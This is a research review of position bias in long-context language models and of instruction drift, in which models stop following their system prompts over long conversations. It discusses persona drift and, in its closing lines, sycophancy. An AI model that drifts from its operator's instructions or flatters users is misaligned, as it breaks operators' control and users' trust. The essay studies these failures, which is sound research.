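In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler, with 50 problems per condition. When the filler consisted of other maths problems with worked solutions, moving the target problem from the end to the middle of 64,000 tokens cut the accuracy of Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash from 96 to 8 per cent. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points. Three other recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, stayed within 6 points of their accuracy with the target at the end. But when the filler was maths questions without solutions, all four recent models lost between 16 and 56 points.

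In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76 per cent of the wrong answers for the middle position matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22 per cent at the end. The models were apparently often solving the wrong problem, an easy mistake in a long list of unanswered questions, so they may not have overlooked the target problem. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the target at the end brought all nine models within 4 percentage points of their normal accuracy. Zhang and colleagues never put the target at the beginning, so their results can't show whether the curve is U-shaped.

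Other results are just as mixed. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth, while Claude-4.5-haiku had a clear U-shape, and its accuracy at logical inference fell to nearly 50 per cent in the middle. In *MGAL* (2026), accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models were best in the middle at filling in a missing sentence. The paper attributes this peak to shallow cues such as overlapping words. An architectural explanation therefore has to allow for large differences between models and tasks.

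### Counting paths

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the main theoretical account. Like Barbero and colleagues' work on over-squashing, it adds up the paths by which information can reach the final token, weighting each path by the attention along it.

With four tokens and two layers, token 1 has four paths to token 4, one for each token at which its information can stop after the first layer. Token 2 has three paths, token 3 has two, and token 4 has one. With L layers, a token x places before the last has

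C(L − 1 + x, x)

paths, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Token 1 therefore has 4 paths with two layers, 10 with three and 20 with four, while token 4 always has one.

If every token attends equally to all the tokens it can see, token 1 supplies 25 per cent of token 4's content after one layer, 52 per cent after two and 72 per cent after three. Wu and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100 per cent as layers are added, whatever the text. The theorem is closely related to rank collapse, because tokens that draw only on the first token become identical. It assumes bounded weights and leaves out residual connections and feed-forward blocks.

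The theorem's rate can be very loose. It limits token j's share of the influence after t layers to roughly (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where ε is the smallest attention weight that the bounds allow. In a text of 1,000 tokens with a score spread of 5.7, the average that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B, ε could be as low as 0.0000033. The theorem would then allow the 500th token to have 85 per cent of the influence after 100 layers.

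The argument fits earlier experiments on attention sinks, cited by Wu and colleagues, in which each token could attend only to a window of recent tokens. Sinks still formed at the start of the whole text, not at the start of each window. When several opening tokens formed a prefix visible to every token, all of them became sinks. In both cases, the sinks were the tokens from which information could reach every other token.

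### Forces that favour recent tokens

A bias towards the first token would not by itself explain why models also use the end of a text well. Residual connections give the end more influence because they let each token keep some of its own information. In the four-token example, if each layer's output is half the token's old vector and half the result of attention, the last token contributes 39 per cent of its own final content, up from 6 per cent without the residual connection.

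Positional encoding can also favour recent tokens. ALiBi, used in models such as BLOOM and MPT, subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. The table shows how these parts combine over two layers, with rounded percentages.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
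| With residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |
| Plus 10% less weight per token of distance | 22% | 19% | 17% | 42% |
| Plus 50% less weight per token of distance | 8% | 13% | 21% | 59% |

The third and fourth rows are U-shaped and the last is not. The same ingredients can produce either result, depending on their strength.

Without residual connections, the mask and the distance penalty don't naturally give a U-shape at all. For a network with t + 1 layers and a penalty of m per token, Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token x places back is, up to constant factors,

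C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

This expression has a single peak, at about x = t/(e^m − 1). With 32 layers and a penalty of 0.1, the peak is roughly 295 tokens back, so the formula would favour the middle of a 600-token text. Their analysis of rotary encodings gives a similar trade-off, with a much weaker decay.

### The U-shape before training

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the U-shape for networks with random weights. Untrained heads spread their attention fairly evenly, much as in the four-token example. Rotary encoding makes no difference before training, because rotating random vectors leaves their distribution unchanged.

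Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text, H the number of layers and α the share of each layer's output that comes from attention. For a long text, the influence on the final token is

ρ(x) = Σᵣ C(H, r) · αʳ · (1 − α)^(H − r) · (ln 1/x)^(r − 1) / (r − 1)!

with r running from 1 to H. The last token gets an additional (1 − α)^H of the total. Here r is the number of layers in which the information travels through attention, and in the remaining layers it stays in the residual stream. A value of ρ = 1 means the same influence as the average token.

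With 24 layers and α = 0.1, for example, the last token has 8 per cent of all the influence. A token 1 per cent of the way into the text has about 7.4 times the average, and a token in the middle has a little under half the average. The middle token is therefore at a disadvantage, but its influence is much greater than in the "dead zone" of order 1/(H − 1)! that Chowdhury describes. The factorial comes from the version without residual connections, and the full formula contains terms that it does not suppress. The distribution of influence also depends on α, even before training. With α = 0.5, the last token's additional share shrinks to one part in 17 million, and nearly all the influence goes to the beginning.

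To test the formula, Chowdhury measured how strongly the final vector of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model responded to small changes in each of 2,048 input tokens. The rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the measurements was 0.99, and removing the rotary encoding hardly changed the profile. This is good evidence that the architecture can produce the U-shape by itself.

In a pretrained version of the same model, tested on 200 texts, the influence of tokens by position was still U-shaped. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 1,000, up from about 100 before training. Training had also spread the last token's advantage over the final 10 to 15 per cent of the text and added spikes of influence at the boundaries between documents.

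### Two outcomes instead of one

In a trained model, attention's share differs from layer to layer. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) use a method they call residual-aware rollout. They estimate attention's share in each layer from the sizes of the residual stream and the attention output, mix the layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix in that proportion, and multiply the resulting matrices together. The last row of the product gives the predicted influence of each input token on the final position.

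Their theorem shows that collapse onto the first token is not inevitable in an infinitely deep network, but depends on attention's share in each layer. If these shares add up to infinity over all the layers, the first token takes all the influence. If the sum is finite, every token permanently keeps some of its own information. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on lead to collapse because their sum grows without limit, whereas shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum and do not. A real model has a fixed number of layers, so the theorem doesn't assign it to either outcome, but it does imply that the total amount of mixing matters, not just the depth.

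Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the predictions with measurements in 30 settings, testing each of ten models (3 to 176 billion parameters) on three collections of text. They measured influence by how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responded to a small change in each of 256 input tokens. They calculated the mismatch as the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, expressed as a fraction of the text's length.

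The mean mismatch was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with attention's share fixed at one half in every layer, and 0.09 with the measured shares. The fixed share's poor fit agrees with Chowdhury's formula, in which a share of one half in a deep network sends nearly everything to the start of the text. At 2,048 tokens, the measured shares still gave the best fit for all ten models, but sometimes only narrowly. For the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, the mismatch was 0.14, against 0.15 with the share fixed at one half.

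They also predicted how the influence of the first and last tenth of the text would change when they multiplied the attention outputs of six models by 0.8 or 1.2. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted. At a factor of 0.8, for instance, the opening tokens of BLOOM lost 0.74 percentage points of influence instead of the predicted 1.21.

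It is debatable how much of this result comes from the architecture. Chowdhury objects that the shares come from trained models, so the method can't separate the effects of design from those of training. For ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues do remove the text's content from the attention scores, but for models with rotary encodings they use averages of the trained attention. They also give a three-token example that satisfies their assumptions about the attention matrix but gives the middle token the largest share, with shares of 2, 84 and 14 per cent. The U-shape they found in the models they measured therefore doesn't follow from the mask and residual connections alone.

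### From influence to wrong answers

Both theories predict how much each input token affects the output, while Liu and colleagues counted wrong answers. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between the two to future work, and Chowdhury does not claim that influence directly measures retrieval accuracy. The gap is large because a token's average influence over many texts mostly reflects where useful information usually appears, and a model could still attend strongly to the middle when a question requires it.

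*Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to linking attention to wrong answers. It examines questions that Vicuna, an older open model, got wrong when the document containing the answer was tenth out of 20. On average, the model gave more attention to documents near the beginning and end than to those in the middle, even after the documents were shuffled. In 74 per cent of the cases, the document that most resembled the model's answer was in the half of the documents that received more attention.

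They then assumed that a document's attention is the sum of its relevance and a bias that depends only on position. To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy document at each position and recorded the attention it received. They subtracted this amount from a real document's attention at the same position to get its calibrated attention. For example, if a document in the middle gets 5 units and the dummy gets 2 there, its calibrated score is 3. If a document at the start gets 8 units and the dummy gets 7 there, its score is only 1. When the right document was in the middle of 20, it ranked in the top three 21 per cent of the time by raw attention and 68 per cent of the time by calibrated attention. The model's attention evidently did depend on the document's relevance, but the position bias obscured this in the raw weights.

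Hsieh and colleagues redistributed the attention inside two models according to the calibrated scores. Accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points for documents in the middle, and improved in 22 of 24 comparisons overall. This is the best evidence that biased attention contributes to the wrong answers. But the method also directs more attention to documents that seem relevant, which might help even if position bias weren't to blame. A useful control would redistribute the attention equally strongly, but with the position estimates scrambled. The experiment also doesn't show where the bias comes from. Hsieh and colleagues list the training text, the architecture and the training process as possible causes.

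Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, argue that much of this bias comes from what models are trained to do. They trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, while models that had to recall only the last few items favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together developed a U-shaped accuracy curve. The architecture was the same each time, so the differences came from the tasks. A Llama model with a billion parameters recalled nearly everything under the combined training, although it also has a causal mask.

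The architecture still matters in this account. Salvatore and colleagues gave the whole-list task to T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, and the model showed no preference for the beginning. A recurrent network, which reads in order, did show this preference, although the path-counting theorem doesn't cover such networks. Disrupting the layers that had attention sinks removed the advantage of early items and lowered recall of the whole list, but had little effect on recall of the last few items. Disrupting attention at other positions, as a control, caused only local damage.

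Wu and colleagues report similar evidence in the path-counting paper. They trained small attention networks to find the label of one of eight items, and saw a U-shape only when the answers in the training data were at the first or last position. When the answers were spread evenly, the networks were biased towards early items, and more strongly with more layers. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether ordinary text has a similar bias towards its beginning and end.

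Training can also reduce the failure without a new architecture. In *Never Lost in the Middle*, He, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a model on tasks that required it to find information regardless of position. The model beat the best earlier models by 13.7 points when the documents were shuffled.

None of these studies compares cumulative influence with accuracy on the same questions in a large language model. Rescaling the attention outputs, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did, would make this comparison possible. Their theory predicts which positions should gain influence, so researchers could check whether the model answers more questions correctly when the facts are at those positions but not when they are elsewhere.

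## Instruction drift and the fading influence of the system prompt

Instruction drift is compatible with the path-counting theories, which predict that tokens at the start of the context, such as those in the system prompt, have more influence than others. Position bias describes how tokens share influence within one text, whereas drift happens as the text grows. When a conversation becomes ten times as long, the average influence per token falls by nine tenths. A token near the beginning might keep seven times the average and still lose nine tenths of its influence.

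The best-known explanation of drift is attention decay, the idea that a model attends less to its system prompt as the conversation goes on. Li and colleagues proposed it in their study of instruction drift.

### Two chatbots in conversation

Li and colleagues had two copies of the same model talk to each other, one as the user and the other as the assistant being tested. Each had its own system prompt. The 100 system prompts covered multiple-choice answers, characters to play, answer formats, facts to remember and languages to speak. Each came with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For example, one system prompt was an instruction to always respond with joy. Its probe question was about the model's most disappointing experience, and the program measured how positive the answer sounded.

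Once a conversation had run for eight rounds, the researchers returned to each round, replaced the user's message with the probe question and scored the new answer. The probes therefore couldn't influence the conversation. In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still dropped by 10 per cent.

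The assistant also gradually began to follow the other chatbot's system prompt, although it had seen only the messages written under that prompt. This points to a rival explanation, that the model imitates the text around it. An assistant that copies its user's cheerful tone will abandon an instruction to be gloomy, no matter how much attention it still gives that instruction.

### Attention that falls in steps

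Li and colleagues looked for attention decay by recording the share of attention that the assistant's tokens gave to the system prompt. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, a 200-token prompt's share would fall smoothly from 20 per cent at token 1,000 to 13 per cent by the end of a 500-token reply.

The measured share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level while the assistant was writing a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. Simple dilution can't produce this pattern, because the assistant's words lengthen the text just as much as the user's do. The dilution bound still holds, since it only sets an upper limit, but something other than the number of tokens must have caused the sharp drops.

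The evidence is also thin. The published curves come from one attention head in LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations, while the drift scores come from a model ten times as large and from GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues say the observation shows only that drift and attention decay occur together. They also found that LLaMA2-7B gave its system prompt more attention after training on human feedback than before, so the size of the decay depends partly on post-training.

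### The cone model

Li and colleagues explain the steps geometrically. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. Attention takes an average of its input vectors with positive weights, so if the inputs lie in a convex cone, the average does too.

Their simplified transformer has no feed-forward blocks or normalisation, and they assume that its value and output matrices never move a vector out of the system prompt's cone by more than a small tolerance. The tokens that the model generates then stay approximately within the cone, which in this account explains the level stretches. They attribute the drops to the user's tokens, which can lie outside the cone and so widen it.

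The assumption about the matrices is strong. A head that reversed the sign of its values would violate it, and the architecture allows this. A bigger problem is that the theorem concerns the directions of vectors, not shares of attention. If a model's tokens all stay in the cone but attend evenly to everything, the prompt's share of attention still falls with each new token. The theorem therefore doesn't imply the stretches of level attention it is meant to explain.

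The result about widening is vacuous at realistic sizes. It says that if the user's tokens point in random directions, the cone fills the whole D-dimensional space with probability at least 1 − η once their number n satisfies

n ≥ 4D + 2 ln(1/η)

With the 8,192 dimensions of the 70B model and a probability of 95 per cent, this takes 32,774 user tokens, but the model's context window holds only 4,096. No choice of 4,096 tokens could fill the space, because filling a D-dimensional space in this way takes at least D + 1 vectors.

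A second result covers partial widening. Up to a constant, each dimension that the user's tokens add multiplies the prompt's fraction of the widened cone by the tolerance, ε. If ε is 0.1, three new dimensions reduce the fraction to about a thousandth. A short message could add that many, but the fraction is a ratio of volumes, and Li and colleagues connect it to attention only by intuition.

### Split-softmax

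If too little attention causes the drift, adding attention should reduce it. Li and colleagues tested this with a method they call split-softmax. Let π be the share of a head's attention that goes to the system prompt, and choose a number k between 0 and 1. The method replaces each attention weight α with

α′ = α · πᵏ / π for tokens in the system prompt,

α′ = α · (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π) for all other tokens.

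The prompt's share becomes πᵏ, and the weights still sum to 1. With π = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the share rises to 0.32, which multiplies each prompt token's weight by 3.2 and every other token's weight by 0.76.

They compared this with two alternatives in LLaMA2-chat-70B, using 20 pairings of five system prompts. One alternative repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods can damage a model's other abilities, so they compared settings that lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by the same number of points.

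For the same loss in general performance, split-softmax worked at least as well as both repetition and guidance. When that loss was small, however, split-softmax worked better in the earlier rounds and repetition worked better in the later ones. Guidance was very effective in the first round but not in extended conversations.

The timing of these results fits poorly with the attention-decay account. Split-softmax increases attention to the prompt by a larger factor as the prompt's share falls. With k = 0.5, it multiplies a share of 10 per cent by 3.2 and a share of 1 per cent by 10. If fading attention were the main problem, the method should have had its greatest advantage late in the conversation. Repetition's success in the later rounds doesn't refute the account, because repetition also draws attention to the instruction by putting a fresh copy near the end. Li and colleagues did not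 include a placebo control.

### Forgetting under a shared continuation

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measures the prompt's influence inside the model instead of relying on attention weights. The title refers to a result in physics that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it.

Two different prompts usually lead to different replies, so a later difference inside the model could be a lasting effect of the prompts or just a response to the replies. Xiang avoided this ambiguity by putting the same human-written passage after both prompts. For example, one prompt might say that it was raining in Paris and the other that it was snowing, with the same encyclopaedia text after each. Any difference between the residual streams at a later token must then come from the prompts.

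The main experiments used 400 pairs of prompts, with 100 pairs each of prompts differing in one word, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, and unrelated sentences. In each case the difference shrank roughly as a power law, t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. If α is 1, the difference halves whenever t doubles, and if α is 0.5, it halves whenever t quadruples. The table gives the average α for the first layer and the deepest layer measured.

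| Model | Untrained, first layer | Untrained, deepest | Trained, first layer | Trained, deepest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | not measured | not measured | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Training makes the difference shrink faster in these models. When t increases 64-fold, 22 per cent of the difference remains if α is 0.36, but only 6 per cent remains if α is 0.66.

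The power law appears even in untrained networks, so it can arise from the architecture alone. Shuffling the sentences of the passage changed untrained Pythia's exponents by no more than 0.01. But how fast a trained model forgets depends partly on its training, so the architecture can't fully explain it.

The size of the original difference hardly affected how fast it faded. In the deepest layer of trained Pythia 160M, α was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. Differences between paraphrases faded more slowly, with an α of 0.59.

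### A theorem about the distant future

Xiang also proves a limit on how slowly the difference can fade. In the first layer, a token can draw on the prompt only directly, and the prompt's share of its attention is at most proportional to P/t, where P is the prompt's length. In the second layer, the token can also draw on earlier tokens of the passage, which have already absorbed something from the prompt. Xiang calls this relay. The earlier tokens' shares are proportional to P, P/2, P/3 and so on down to P/t, and their average is about P(ln t)/t. Each further layer adds another factor of about ln t, so for L layers the difference is at most

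C · P · (L + ln t)^(L − 1) / t

The constant C depends on the weights. The theorem covers models that normalise the input to each block, provided the vectors entering the normalisation never get too close to zero. Xiang checked this condition on the measured texts but could not prove it in general. The theorem doesn't cover ALiBi or layers that attend only to nearby tokens, so it excludes many of the hybrid models of 2026.

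The bound is uninformative for trained networks, as Xiang acknowledges, because it is useful only when t is much larger than P · e^D, where D is the spread of the attention scores. In untrained Pythia 160M, the typical spread is about 2, so e^D is below 10. After training, the typical spread in the first three layers is 17 to 18. For a 25-token prompt (P = 25), P · e^D is then more than 600 million tokens, far beyond the model's context window of 2,048. In the deep layers the spread reaches at least 69, partly because of attention sinks.

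More layers make this worse. Even with C and P both set to 1, the bound for a 12-layer model doesn't fall below 1 until t reaches about 10¹⁹.

A simpler model does better for untrained networks. It assumes that every head attends evenly and gives each layer a single strength, which Xiang fitted to the data. The model closely reproduced the curves for all 15 measured layers of untrained Pythia 1B, but the first layers of untrained Qwen did not follow it. Xiang has no comparable model for trained networks and treats their exponents as measurements rather than as predictions.

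### Reading the prompt directly or through other tokens

Xiang split each attention output in Pythia 160M into a part that came directly from the prompt and a part relayed by the tokens in between. Before training, the relayed part made up 73 to 97 per cent of the remaining squared difference in the layers after the first, and it barely faded. The prompt's lasting influence in an untrained network therefore comes mostly through the intermediate tokens.

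Relay began to weaken early in training, between 0.3 and 1 billion tokens. Attention sinks appeared later, so they can't have started the faster forgetting in this model. By the end of training, the direct and relayed parts partly cancelled each other out, and Xiang considers only their sum reliable.

This analysis also suggests that the attention curves of Li and colleagues are not a good measure of the prompt's influence, although attention to the prompt may fall as its influence fades. The share of attention that went to the prompt predicted the rate of forgetting only for a short period early in training. Before that, the share did not reflect influence that arrived through relay. Later, much of the attention went to sinks inside the prompt, which carried nothing specific to its content.

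### A boost and its placebo

Xiang then tried to cancel the dilution by adding s · ln(n/P) to every attention score between a later token and a prompt token, where n is the current length of the text, P is the length of the prompt, and s sets the strength. When the text is 40 times as long as the prompt, full strength (s = 1) multiplies the exponential of each prompt token's score by 40. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, this would exactly make up for the longer text.

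As a placebo, Xiang applied the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage. The table shows α in the deepest measured layer of trained Pythia 160M and the increase in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Strength s | α, boost to prompt | Perplexity | α, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
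| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed forgetting far more than the placebo did. At full strength, though, the placebo produced 30 per cent of the prompt boost's effect in this layer and about half in the sixth. Xiang's explanation is that the tokens just after the prompt already carry traces of it, so boosting them also slows forgetting. Text from before the prompt would have made a cleaner placebo, because the causal mask stops tokens from taking in information from later ones.

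Adjusting the strength for each head separately stopped the forgetting altogether but raised perplexity by at least 140 per cent. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting observed in these networks, but a successful repair can't establish that. The placebo comparison also concerns differences inside the model and doesn't test whether the model obeys an instruction.

### Answering only in French

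Xiang gave two small Qwen2.5 assistants a system prompt telling them to answer only in French, and had them write 2,048 tokens. The 0.5B model stayed entirely in French in 31 per cent of its outputs, which rose to 94 per cent with a boost of s = 0.5. The 1.5B model's share rose from 84 per cent to between 94 and 100 per cent, depending on the boost.

A constant boost of the same average strength worked just as well in the 1.5B model. If the prompt's influence fades because the text keeps growing, a boost that grows with the text should do better. Extra attention to the instruction clearly helped, but this result does not support the logarithmic correction that the dilution formula suggests.

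As a side effect, the boost raised the share of outputs in which the 1.5B model discussed the instruction in the second half, from 19 per cent to between 56 and 69 per cent. Much of this discussion was filler, because the experiment forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

A more natural test used eight-turn conversations in which the user, writing in English, kept asking for the next chapter of a story. Each condition had 32 conversations. Without a boost, 25 of them (78 per cent) stayed in French throughout. This rose to 29 (91 per cent) with the stronger of two growing boosts, and to 28 (88 per cent) with a constant boost of the same average strength. Xiang describes these differences as trends, not significant effects.

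An instruction to write in French is also unusual because following it leaves evidence in the text. In a small experiment with freely generated text, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the model's output after 512 tokens, with 81 to 84 per cent accuracy, but could no longer detect details, phrasing or genre. A model that has written three paragraphs in French is likely to continue in French even if the system prompt has lost all its influence. An instruction never to mention a competitor's product isn't reinforced in this way, because obeying it leaves nothing in the text to copy.

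All of this comes from one independent researcher, who ran the experiments on a laptop with models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. The models used to measure forgetting had only been pretrained, and Xiang notes that training on dialogue might change how fast a model forgets its system prompt.

### Whether drift keeps growing

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) dispute the common assumption that drift accumulates without limit. They asked models to rewrite a passage over eight turns while obeying fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and an academic tone. Meanwhile, the user asked for increasingly informal changes. At each turn, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

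The divergence fluctuated around a fairly stable level in each model. Dongre and colleagues describe this with a recurrence, in which the divergence D at the next turn is

D(t + 1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is a systematic pull, η is random noise and δ is the effect of any reminder. If g is negative when D is high and positive when D is low, the divergence keeps returning to an equilibrium. They estimated that equilibrium by fitting a straight line, a + bD, to the change in D from one turn to the next and finding where the line crosses zero, at D = −a/b.

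| Model | Equilibrium | With reminders | Slope b | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.96 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.8 | 15.7 | −1.05 | −1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4 | 17.6 | −1.43 | −2.44 |

Dongre and colleagues read the negative slopes as evidence of a restoring force, but pure noise would also produce negative slopes. Suppose the divergence at each turn is an independent random number with an average of 15. The expected next value is always 15, so the expected change is −3 after an 18 and +3 after a 12. The slope is then −1, although nothing is pulling the model back. Three of the six fitted slopes are within 0.05 of −1.

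The slope of −2.44 is even stranger, because under the fitted equation each deviation from the equilibrium would be followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, making the process unstable. More likely, eight turns are too few for a reliable fit. The claim that reminders consistently lower the equilibrium doesn't hold for Llama 3.1 70B either, whose fitted equilibrium rose. In a second set of experiments, where the models played customers of a shop or an airline, reminders reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent in all three models tested.

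These results suggest that drift can level off, but they don't rule out dilution. If every turn has the same length and attention is even, a short prompt's share of attention falls by half between the first and second turns, and by only an eighth between the seventh and eighth. Over eight turns, this curve is hard to distinguish from one that approaches a fixed level. Much longer conversations would make the difference clear, because dilution keeps halving the share every time the length doubles.

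*ContextEcho* (2026) studies newer models over longer conversations. It tracks persona drift, a departure from a model's usual character, through coding sessions. The drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and then declined slightly, the opposite of what we would expect from steady dilution. The amount of drift depended on the preceding text, with sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code causing about twice as much as sessions from OpenAI's Codex in the same model. In an extension from September 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 drifted most (+1.20), GPT-6 hardly drifted at all, and Fable 5.1 was in between.

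### Drift that depends on the subject

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that the subject of a conversation made a large difference to drift. An account based only on length can't explain this, because it predicts about as much drift in a long conversation about spreadsheets as in an equally long one about grief.

Researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average residual stream for each role. They then subtracted the average across all roles from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour. The result is a direction inside the model that they call the Assistant Axis. A high position along it means the model is behaving like its usual assistant character. Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to adopt other identities, so the direction affects behaviour.

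Next, they simulated 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long, with another AI model playing the user. During coding and writing help, the models drifted slightly but stayed within their usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved far from the assistant end. This happened in all three models, whichever AI played the user.

The content of the user's latest message predicted the model's next position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but barely predicted how far the model moved from its previous position (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before, though they point out that the message itself depends on the conversation so far. In one case, a model that had been playing a criminal returned to its usual range after the user asked for a series of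 ordinary explanations, even as the conversation grew longer.

Attention decay can't explain these results in the usual way, because the models had no system prompt whose influence could fade. Their assistant character came from training. Lu and colleagues therefore studied a different kind of drift from Li and colleagues. A model could keep its assistant character while no longer following an instruction to answer in French, and the two kinds of drift may have different causes.

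### Getting lost after two turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) describes failures that start so early in a conversation that its length is an unlikely cause. Laban and Hayashi split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. For example, a maths problem about making snowballs began with only the question of how long it would take, and later messages gave the production rate, the target and the rate of melting.

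Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39 per cent lower when the instruction was split over several turns than when the model got it all at once. Putting the same pieces in a single message preserved 95 per cent of the original performance, so rewording wasn't the reason for the drop. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the problem appeared as soon as the instruction was split over two turns, and using up to eight turns made little further difference to reliability.

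Laban and Hayashi attribute the failures largely to the models' own replies. The models proposed complete answers too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on those answers when new information arrived. The effect of reminders supports this. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91 when it received all the pieces in one message and 59 when it received them over several turns. Restating everything in a final message put the whole instruction at the end of the text, where fading attention should not have been a problem. But the earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation, and the score rose only to 77, recovering about half of the loss.

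The task differs somewhat from instruction drift because the models were assembling an instruction rather than retaining one. But in both cases a chatbot's earlier replies are part of the context, so if it breaks a rule once, the context for later replies includes an example of the rule being broken.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Newer models may also drift from instructions without forgetting them. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) asked seven models to keep improving a research proposal within fixed constraints. At the end of the conversation, the models could still restate the constraints almost perfectly when asked, but their proposals no longer satisfied them.

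This counts against the idea that the system prompt becomes unreadable. It is weaker evidence against attention decay, because a question about the constraints prompts the model to attend to them, while a request for a better proposal may not. A model might retrieve a rule perfectly when asked and still give it too little weight while writing.

Models may sometimes appear to drift because an instruction is unclear. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studied AI agents that managed a budget, including stocks they already held. GPT-5 mini didn't always pursue its goal when the system prompt left it unclear whether it had to use the whole budget, but it did so consistently when the prompt explicitly required this. The change affected the other models less. Researchers who test only one wording could mistake such a misunderstanding for drift.

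*DIAL* (2026) reports an effect that is harder to explain by attention decay alone. Its method pushes the model towards a chosen concept at every token, so the push doesn't depend on attention to a distant instruction. The effect still weakened over a conversation. Across turns two to ten, the score averaged 0.65 lower than when the model answered the same requests separately. Training on long contexts reduced this decline. By the tenth turn the original version scored 0.75, while the version with long-context training stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Something in the accumulated conversation must have weakened the push, and training could counteract much of that.

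*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still lists attention decay as a contributing mechanism. It cites Robinette and colleagues (2026), who found that compliance in several kinds of model falls systematically as conversations get longer. But longer conversations usually also contain more changes of subject and more mistakes, so this correlation is consistent with all the explanations.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

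Researchers could vary these factors one at a time by adding neutral text without changing the subject, changing the subject without changing the length, or correcting the mistakes in the model's earlier replies. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

| Change to the conversation | Fading attention | Subject matter | Model's earlier mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
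| Add neutral text | More drift | No change | No change |
| Change the subject, keep the length | No change | More or less drift | No change |
| Correct earlier mistakes, keep the length | No change | No change | Less drift |

Bounded drift isn't a separate column because it describes the shape of the curve and could result from any of these causes. If the causes act together, the experiment would show how much each contributes.

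Researchers could also measure how well the model obeys an instruction in the system prompt while boosting its attention to either the system prompt or a placebo message. If fading attention causes the drift, only boosting the system prompt should help, and it should help more as the conversation gets longer. The instruction should leave no trace in the text when the model obeys it, so that the model can't copy its earlier behaviour.

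Outsiders can run that test only on open models, not on closed ones such as GPT-6. Xiang has also released software that measures α in any standard language model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If fading influence causes instruction drift, models with a higher α should depart from their system prompts sooner.

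## Sycophancy, attention patterns and preference training

Fading attention is an unlikely cause of sycophancy. A system prompt gets further away as a conversation grows, but the opinion that sways a chatbot is often in the message it has just received. Researchers have proposed other links between attention and a model's tendency to agree, and their work supports quite different claims.

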